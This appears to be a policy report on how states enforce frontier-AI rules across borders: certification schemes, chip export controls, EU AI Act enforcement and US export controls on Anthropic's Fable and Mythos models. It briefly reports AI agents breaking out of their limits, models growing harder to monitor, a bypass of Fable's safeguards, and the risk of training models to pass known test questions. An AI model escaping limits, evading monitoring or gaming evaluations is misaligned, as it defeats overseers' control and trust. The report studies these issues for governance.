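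Trager and colleagues' most original proposal is to make trade restrictions a condition of certification. Governments often fail to punish a state that breaks an agreement, because each hopes that another will take on the burden. Under the proposal, a member that kept trading with an uncertified state could lose its own certificate, so members would restrict such trade by default. Trager and colleagues admit that this could backfire if a country with a large market left, because other members would have to choose between trading with it and staying certified, and several might leave too.

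### Aviation audits as a model

The proposal draws heavily on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, audits how governments oversee their airlines, airports and air traffic services. It publishes each state's level of compliance, but grounding a plane is up to national authorities. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can restrict that country's airlines.

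The FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. The restriction hurt even airlines whose planes may have been safe, so they had a strong reason to press their government for better inspectors.

As evidence that such systems work, Trager and colleagues cite a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. But most of this period came before ICAO began its universal audits in 1999, and better engines, navigation and training must also explain much of the improvement. The average state puts into effect only about 70% of what the audits check.

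Their other figure comes from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is better evidence that outside pressure can change national laws, but it does not show that criminals launder less money, which Trager and colleagues acknowledge is hard to measure.

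### Certification through access to chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar scheme enforced by limits on chip exports. An International AI Agency would set safeguards and judge whether each state's regulation of frontier AI complied with them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that did not comply.

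Belfield takes the idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to countries that do not accept IAEA safeguards. Advanced chips may be even easier to control, because many steps in their production each depend on only one to three companies. The chips also go out of date within a few years, so a state cannot stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long.

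The agreement would develop in four phases. Governments would first set up a registry of chips, which could start with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and its largest customers. They would then record who was responsible for each chip and carry out random audits. Later chips would have built-in security features. Timing a chip's reply to a coded challenge could give an estimate of its location, since a chip smuggled from Europe to China would answer slightly too late. States would wait until the last phase to withhold chips from countries that failed the agency's assessment.

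| | Aviation | Trager and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses states | ICAO, and authorities such as the FAA | An International AI Organization | An International AI Agency |
| What a failing state loses | Routes for its airlines | Markets for its AI products, and perhaps chips | Large supplies of advanced chips |
| Where officials can enforce it | At airports | At borders and online | At chip makers and exporters |

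### Incentives to join

Trager and colleagues' plan relies mainly on countries joining so that they can sell to members. This incentive would work well on a mid-sized country whose developer needs foreign customers, but badly on the United States, because members would have to give up many of the most capable models if it stayed out. The loss would be immediate for a hospital in B, while the benefit of a safer world would be hard to see. The plan therefore needs the leading home states to join near the start, although Trager and colleagues think a small group could begin and expand.

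Import restrictions would also be hard to apply to anything except the model itself. Customs officers can check which airline owns a plane, but they cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified chatbot to design a pump. Members would do better to restrict only AI services, not ordinary goods.

Belfield's scheme would put more pressure on countries that want to train frontier models but cannot make the chips than on those that only host users or download published weights. It also depends on the United States and its allies continuing to restrict chip exports. Belfield expected the controls to keep strong political support, but in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip, which is more powerful than those allowed under earlier rules. It is hard for a government to promise chips as a reward for safety if it also trades them for other favours.

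Belfield concedes that countries without chips may smuggle them, develop their own or find ways to train with fewer. Some would also resent a few rich states deciding who may have the technology. He thinks the agency is more likely to start without China, which would make agreement easier but leave out one of the two most important home states.

### Checking the regulators

Under both schemes, an international body would have to check whether a national regulator does its job. It could read the law, count the inspectors and ask for examples of enforcement. Judging whether the regulator was right to approve a particular model would be harder, because the home state often wants to protect the details needed to decide.

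ICAO also has to judge whether national regulators are careful, but it has independent evidence, because careless inspection sooner or later leads to crashes or near misses. The worst harms from frontier AI may be so rare that a careless regulator looks as successful as a careful one for years. The international AI body could partly make up for this by retesting a random sample of models through their APIs. Trager and colleagues would also allow states to run their own checks on each other, as the FAA does with other countries' aviation authorities.

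Chips are easier to verify, since inspectors can count them and check their serial numbers. However, a chip's location does not show what the chip is computing. Belfield suggests sending challenges to randomly chosen chips, which would fail to respond in time if they were being used for an unreported training run. On-site inspections could follow, but he expects these to take a long time. The IAEA, founded in 1957, settled on its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s.

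### The lack of agreed safety tests

Both schemes need a standard that regulators can apply to a model, and governments have not agreed on one. Aviation authorities can measure whether an aircraft climbs safely after an engine fails, but no equally settled test exists for whether a model will deceive its users or help an amateur make a virus. Trager and colleagues recognise this and would apply their system only where states agreed sufficiently on minimum standards.

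Compute thresholds would also cause problems. The example threshold of 10^24 operations is only a tenth of the EU's, which is itself under review. An international organisation would have to update such numbers often, and each change could cause a member to lose its certificate. Deciding on a change might require knowledge of new training methods that the leading states do not want to share.

The organisation could begin with duties that are easier to check, such as protecting weights from theft, reporting incidents and giving independent testers access before release. B could recognise A's supervision of these duties now and keep running its own tests for biological and cyber risks. That would spare the provider some paperwork, but not the most time-consuming evaluation.

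## Enforcement against a provider abroad

If a state doesn't rely on another country's regulator, it has to enforce its own law against a company whose staff, servers and money may all be abroad. Officials in B can write to the provider in A, fine it and ask to test its model, but they cannot search its offices there without A's consent. Their success depends mostly on what the provider would lose by ignoring them.

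### Powers under the AI Act

The EU's powers over foreign model providers are unusually detailed and have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 88 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, gives the Commission alone the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. Others can bring the Commission evidence. Under Article 89, for example, the programmer in C could complain that the provider had withheld documents she needed for the triage tool. Under Article 90, the scientific panel can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

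According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, informal talks are the AI Office's "first tool of choice", and it reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of its request. The provider or its authorised representative must reply. A lawyer can answer for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for any errors.

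If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92* or have independent experts do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand access to the source code, the weights and the computers that run the model, and this access can be at least as extensive as that of the provider's own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the testers did, because the provider could otherwise learn the test questions and train its model to pass them.

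The AI Office can test a public chatbot without help by opening an account like any other customer. But it needs the provider's cooperation to see how the model behaves without its safeguards, or to examine a version not yet released to the public.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the Union. The article sets no such condition for withdrawing a model, even though withdrawal is a harsher measure. Every measure must still be necessary and appropriate. If a provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. For a model that stays on the provider's servers, withdrawal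 and recall both mean blocking access for users in the Union.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention such interim measures, so a provider could argue in court that the Commission has given itself a power that the Act does not contain.

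| Step | What the provider must do | If the provider ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Send documents and answers by the deadline | A fine, and possibly an evaluation |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Give access to the model | A fine |
| Order to reduce a risk (Article 93) | Change the model or its safeguards | A fine, and possibly a restriction |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Limit or stop the model's supply in the Union | A fine; the Commission has no express power to cut off the service itself |
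| Fine (Article 101) | Pay | Enforcement through national courts against assets in the Union |

The maximum fine under Article 101 is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, so the percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory owe €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently.

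Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It normally has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. Each formal request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company disobeys, but it sets no rate for them and expressly authorises only fines. The Commission may therefore be unable to penalise a provider for each day it refuses to open its model to testers.

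A company can also answer requests slowly or incompletely. In July 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that the Chinese online shop Temu had failed to comply with several requests for information under the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation. According to the law firm Sorainen, officials had also made an unannounced inspection in Ireland in December 2025, which they could do because Temu had premises there. Mondaq explains that the AI Act also allows inspections, but for certain AI systems rather than models. The AI Office could use that power against a company that makes both a model and the chatbot built on it, if the company has an office in the Union.

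### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives that date for the information requests. Mondaq gives 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already quoted a Commission spokesman on the requests on 26 August. The 29 August date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Henna Virkkunen of the Commission published that weekend.

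One set of requests, on safety and security, asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they protect those models, how they use outside experts to test them and how they monitor them after release. The other set asked companies that had published no training-data summary to supply one and to explain how they comply with EU copyright law. Mondaq counts more than 30 companies in this second group, while Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives that figure for both groups combined.

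Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In some other areas of EU law, companies do not have to answer a simple request, although they must not mislead officials if they do. But for models, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, so it would be risky for a provider to rely on the title.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. The AI Office will find it harder to enforce the requests against the Chinese companies, because some may have no staff or money in the Union. The Commission has not said whether these companies replied.

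In the meantime the Commission's language had become tougher. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier answered a question about OpenAI's AI agents, which had repeatedly broken out of their limits. He said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026), but announced no action against any particular model. The Commission also said that it was building its own secure test environments (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

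On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

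Both companies replied on 24 November, 18 days later, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month or in January. Publicly, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), some lawyers doubt whether the Act covers incidents during testing. By 6 December, the Commission had not fined anyone or withdrawn any model.

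The new powers probably gave companies more reason to cooperate. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described the Commission as dependent on companies volunteering access. OpenAI had offered access to its model GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings about it. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing models from both companies. Anthropic had agreed to this before the powers took effect, so the threat of a formal demand may have mattered more than an actual demand.

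Staffing is a slower problem to solve. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor developers, from new firms to OpenAI and DeepSeek. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. In November, Pour Demain and other groups urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

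### What a company loses by refusing

Let C be the cost to the provider of obeying an order, F the fine for ignoring it, S the money and property that authorities in B can seize, and V the future profit the provider would lose if B cut off its service. A provider that cares only about money will obey if

C < min(F, S) + V

A large fine may have no effect on a provider with little to lose in B. Suppose, using invented figures, that obeying an order would cost €50 million and the fine for refusing is €300 million. A provider that has €20 million within B's reach and expects to earn another €400 million there would lose €420 million by refusing, so it obeys. A provider that has nothing in B and expects to earn €2 million there would lose only that €2 million, so it ignores the order, and would do the same if the fine were €3 billion.

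S can include money that customers in B still owe the provider. If the hospital owes the provider €500,000 for access to the model, a court in B can usually order the hospital to pay the state instead. A European Commission fine is enforceable in every member state, so officials could look for such debts across the EU. The largest American developers also have Irish subsidiaries and many European business customers, so they have far more assets within reach of enforcement than a company that gives its model away.

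Officials can rarely collect a fine in the provider's home country. American courts generally refuse to enforce another government's fines, and a treaty to change that would have to cover fines against American companies. The home government may also retaliate. Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen relations with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

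### The fines against Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a company in New York, has collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet. Its customers, mainly American police forces, upload a picture of someone and get back matching photographs with links to where they appeared. European data protection authorities found that the company had broken the GDPR by processing Europeans' faces without a legal basis.

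| Authority | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2023 | €5.2 million, for not complying with the 2022 decision |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million if the violations continued |

The fines against Clearview come to €95.7 million, excluding the extra Dutch penalty. As far as is publicly known, the authorities have collected none of it. Clearview argued that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The United Kingdom also fined it about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned that fine in 2023, but a higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that the British regulator had jurisdiction, and sent the case back.

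Clearview had no significant property in Europe and had given up on selling there, so both S and V in the formula were close to zero, and it lost little by ignoring the authorities. Americans who sued it in the United States did better. In 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave them 23% of the company, a stake then worth roughly $50 million.

Efforts to enforce the law against Clearview have since extended to the people who run it. The Dutch authority said it was examining whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible, and in October 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. A conviction could make it risky for the managers to travel to Europe.

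Regulators can also act against local users. In 2021 Sweden fined its police about €250,000 for using Clearview unlawfully. If the provider in A ignored every letter, officials in B could forbid the hospital to use the provider's model. That would work well against hospitals and banks, which regulators already supervise, but poorly against millions of people with the app on their phones.

Clearview is a poor guide to how OpenAI or Anthropic would behave, because they want European customers, but a developer that publishes its weights and neither earns money in Europe nor plans to is more likely to act as Clearview did.

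### Italy's orders to OpenAI and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, though it had a representative there. The company blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day.

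In April the Garante published a list of conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI explained its use of data more clearly, gave people a way to object to it and added an age check, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

OpenAI had little revenue at stake in Italy. When the Garante later fined it €15 million, the company said the fine was nearly 20 times what it had earned there in the period concerned, which implies revenue of less than €1 million. But several European authorities were considering action of their own, and in April 2023 they set up a joint task force on ChatGPT, so the profit at risk was closer to that of the whole European market.

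The fine achieved less than the order. The Garante announced it in December 2024, about 20 months after ChatGPT returned. A court in Rome suspended the fine in 2025 and annulled it in March 2026, so Italy will collect nothing unless a higher court restores it.

Some users also got around the block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered, while the use of tools to bypass blocks rose. This circumvention mattered little to the Garante, because it wanted OpenAI to change its practices for everyone. It would matter far more if a model were dangerous in itself.

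DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reacted differently. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked it what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The next day its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, but people who already had the app could keep using it, and at first the website still worked.

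Even a complete block would have left the model itself available, because DeepSeek had published the weights of R1. By the end of that week, both Microsoft and Amazon were offering it through their clouds. An Italian company could therefore use R1 without sending any data to China. That solved most of the privacy problem, but it would not have helped if the danger had been the model's abilities.

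DeepSeek cooperated with some foreign authorities. In February 2025 it suspended new downloads in South Korea after the country's data protection authority raised concerns, and the app returned in April with a revised privacy policy. It later gave Italy's competition authority binding commitments to warn users more clearly that its answers can be false. Its first reply to the Garante may have reflected inexperience as much as defiance, since the company had become famous worldwide only in the month it replied.

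### App stores, cloud companies, payments and network blocks

When a provider refuses to obey, officials can turn to the companies that connect it with its customers. Many of these companies have offices and property in B.

App stores are the easiest intermediaries to reach, because Apple and Google control most of what people install on their phones. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to both companies as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. They had to review the report but did not have to agree with it, so a state that wants certainty needs a law that lets it order the removal. Removal keeps most new users from installing the app but does not affect the website or the API.

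A cloud company that resells the model is a better target if the customers are businesses. It has data centres that officials can visit, large revenues to lose and contracts that identify each customer. But Article 93 of the AI Act applies only to the model's provider, so the AI Office has no express power to order a reseller to stop. A national authority might be able to order this under another law, such as medical device law if clinics were using the model for triage.

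Cutting off card payments can seriously damage a company that sells subscriptions. On 30 September 2006 the US Congress passed a law to stop banks and card companies from handling payments for unlawful online gambling. PartyGaming, an online poker company based in Gibraltar, lost more than half its market value in a day and soon left the American market, which had supplied most of its revenue. A similar law could do similar damage to an AI provider that charges programmers for API access. It would be useless against a free chatbot, and determined customers could pay in cryptocurrency.

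Finally, B can order internet companies to block the provider's addresses. Users can get around most such blocks with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. Blocks can also cut off unrelated services, which often share the same addresses. In October 2024 Italy's system against pirated football broadcasts briefly blocked part of Google Drive. A similar mistake in blocking an API could stop software at hospitals that do not use the banned model.

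Together, these measures would make a hosted model inconvenient enough that most people would switch to another. They would do much less to stop a few skilled attackers, who need only one working route to it. None of the measures can recall weights that people have already downloaded, although the Commission could ask the provider to remove the files from its own pages, and a national authority might persuade a hosting site to do the same.

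### Services that the customer asked for

A company can also deny that it offered anything in the host state. EU financial law accepts this argument in limited cases, which lawyers call reverse solicitation. Under the rules for investment firms and under MiCA, a firm from outside the Union needs no European licence to serve a client who approached the firm "at its own exclusive initiative".

If a woman in Milan finds the website of a crypto exchange in Singapore herself and opens an account, the exchange can serve her without a MiCA licence. It cannot then use the account to market new kinds of crypto-assets or services to her, and it loses the exemption if it attracted her through advertising in the Union. The rule lets people in Europe keep a foreign bank or broker, and it means firms do not need a licence everywhere a client lives.

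The exemption is easy to abuse because the firm usually holds the evidence of who approached whom. In January 2021, just after Brexit ended British firms' passporting rights, ESMA warned that some were asking clients to tick a box stating that they had come on their own initiative, and that others had put the statement in their standard terms. An exchange can also pay an influencer to recommend it and then treat each follower who signs up as a spontaneous customer.

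Lawmakers responded by basing the test on the firm's conduct rather than on what the client signs. Under MiCA, contract clauses and disclaimers have no bearing on whether the firm solicited the client, and promotion by others on the firm's behalf counts as solicitation. Supervisors should interpret solicitation broadly under ESMA's guidelines, to include online advertisements, sponsorship and influencers. But they still have to find the advertisement and connect it to the firm, which is difficult when the firm is in Singapore and the advertisement disappears after a day.

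The AI Act contains no such exemption for models. An exemption would cover most of the cases the rule is meant to catch, because people usually seek out an AI service themselves. ChatGPT gained its first hundred million users with hardly any advertising, and DeepSeek's app reached the top of the download charts in much the same way. Nearly every doctor in B who uses the provider's chatbot could truthfully say that she sought it out herself.

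The argument is more persuasive when a provider has tried to stay out of B. If the provider in A blocks users in B, refuses cards issued there and excludes B in its terms, a doctor who gets in through a virtual private network has gone to some trouble to reach the service. B could reasonably treat that as her own choice, if the company closes the gaps it knows about. A company that nominally blocks B while thousands of accounts there pay it every month should not get the same benefit. B could use the company's payment records to tell the two cases apart.

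## Permission from the provider's own government

A provider can obey every law in B and still lose its customers there, because the government of A can forbid it to serve them. The United States did this in June 2026, when it used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Within hours, no customer anywhere could use either model.

### Listed items, licences and exceptions

Export controls let a government decide which foreigners may receive goods, software and technical knowledge that could help an enemy. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls for most civilian items with possible military uses.

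An American company that wants to sell a chipmaking machine to a factory in Malaysia first checks whether the export rules apply. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover nearly everything in the United States and nearly everything of American origin, wherever it is. The company then looks for the machine on the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of controlled item a classification number. Whether the company needs an export licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use, and an exception may excuse it from applying for one. Most ordinary goods are not on the list and can go to most countries without a licence.

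The rules still apply after the machine arrives. The factory may need American permission to resell it to a company in another country, or even to another company in Malaysia.

An export can also happen without anything leaving the United States. If the company shows the controlled plans to an Indian engineer at its office in Texas, the law treats this as an export to India, unless she is a permanent resident of the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". *Deemed Export*, guidance from the American physics laboratory SLAC, lists reading plans, conversation and hands-on training among the ways it can happen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* applies the rule to technology and source code but not to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs.

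BIS can also notify a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for a particular item. This "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

### Models that stay on the server

When a doctor in B uses a model that runs in A, the weights stay in A, so it is unclear what the provider has exported. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three possibilities, which would affect the hospital very differently.

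| What the government treats as the export | Effect on the hospital in B | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | None, as long as they stay in A | Few, since weights resemble other controlled technology |
| Certain dangerous answers | It loses those answers | The government must say which controlled item the answers help someone make or use |
| Any access to the model | It loses the model | Export controls have not traditionally covered the remote use of software |

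Treating access as an export is the hardest position to defend. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that the cloud industry has long relied on. Under these opinions, using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under the export rules. The vote suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked the power to do this, though legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

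The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory with access may eventually gain much of the technology through distillation, by training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to object code, which the deemed-export rule leaves out even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from it. The distillation argument also applies much more to a customer who sends millions of prompts than to a doctor who sends ten a day, so it could justify limits on bulk use more easily than a ban on every foreigner.

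The rules do not cover already published software and information. A company that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download may therefore need no licence, even though it gives foreigners far more access to the model than a company that only answers their prompts.

### The January 2025 rule on model weights

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule to control model weights directly, along with new limits on chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework*, 2025). The rule added a new class to the control list, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of advanced models, with a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute (Mondaq, *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls*).

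Under this rule, the provider in A would have needed a licence to put a copy of such a model in a data centre in B, unless an exception applied. It would not have needed one to let the hospital use the model through an API.

BIS has not enforced the rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. When Anthropic released its new models a year later, it had no general rule from which to learn that it might need a licence.

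### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in their own software.

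Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to obtain a licence "until further notice" before giving any foreign national access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. The law firm HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

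The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so blocking internet addresses outside the country would not have been enough. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Even a check that stopped 99.9% of foreigners would have let in 100,000 if 100 million had tried to use Fable. Anthropic therefore shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.

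The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the weakness was serious and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method was narrow and that other public models could do the same things without any such workaround. American and British government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before launch. The Commerce Department has published no evaluation that would let outsiders judge who was right.

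The disagreement was partly about the standard for restricting a model. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts a narrow standard, which allows a government to restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, with a broad one, which allows it to restrict any model that has a sensitive ability. Anthropic was arguing for the narrow standard, on the grounds that withdrawing one model achieves little if others can find the same flaws. The broad standard is defensible because a government that waits for proof that a model adds something new may act too late. It is also easier to apply, because officials do not have to keep track of every rival model. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive ability, so officials could restrict almost any of them.

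### Release in stages

Anthropic negotiated with the government daily instead of suing it. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos, along with the foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* was among the first to report the letter. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that allies abroad had also lost a tool for defending their computer systems.

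On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | A small group of trusted organisations |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign access | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts named partners | No customers | Named American organisations |
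| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | The public, from 1 July | The named organisations, with others to follow |

The government got commitments from Anthropic in return. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of future models. Anthropic also trained a new filter to block the reported method. It said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos to more partners, including foreign ones, although it no longer needed a licence to do so.

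### The legal grounds

The letter of 12 June relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, in the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither provision fits the order well. The military-intelligence rule covers particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner, including Canadian office workers. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported capabilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The emerging-technologies provision does not settle whether answering a prompt is an export.

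On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the 2018 act's procedure for identifying emerging technologies, which involves other agencies and public notice (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, because "is informed" letters do not need one (S&P Global, 2026). That answers the question for the military-intelligence rule, but it does not obviously settle whether the department met the requirements of the 2018 act.

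Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and argued that the department had exceeded its powers. The controls ended a week later, so the courts had little time to decide.

The order's weak legal basis did not slow Anthropic's compliance. Nearly all the company's assets were within the American government's reach, and its managers could have faced prosecution at home. European authorities did not have this power over Clearview AI. A provider will usually obey its home state, even when the order is legally doubtful, sooner than it will obey a well-founded order from a host state.

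### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June, ten days before the letter. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a secret test of how well AI models can attack or defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

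The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government then helps choose those partners. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

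Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, though many accounts describe them as coming before the public release. If the provider plans to give its model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October, the government could have access from 1 September. The hospital in B would have to wait until the partners had finished, perhaps for several more weeks.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or approval requirement. That provision does not legally rule out what happened to Anthropic, because the Commerce Department relied on other laws and the order does not change agencies' existing powers. Still, a developer reading the order on 2 June could reasonably have thought it could release a model without permission.

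The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as "stopping short of formal licensing". It notes that a voluntary scheme will miss some models if major developers stay out, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August. It was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders did not know which models it covered, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

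### Voluntary review or licensing

Conner had already argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that the framework is voluntary in name only. Apart from the Anthropic case, his main evidence is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released only to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

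The administration says it runs a voluntary scheme and uses its export powers when a particular model is dangerous. Kessler told the House committee that the Anthropic decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, and he declined to confirm reports that Amazon's chief executive had prompted it. He also said he did not think more regulation meant more national security. But when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had "tools" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's procedure.

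That answer is the strongest evidence for Conner's view. A developer can legally skip the review, but it knows the government may shut its model down days after launch. With so much revenue at stake, it would be foolish not to ask the government first.

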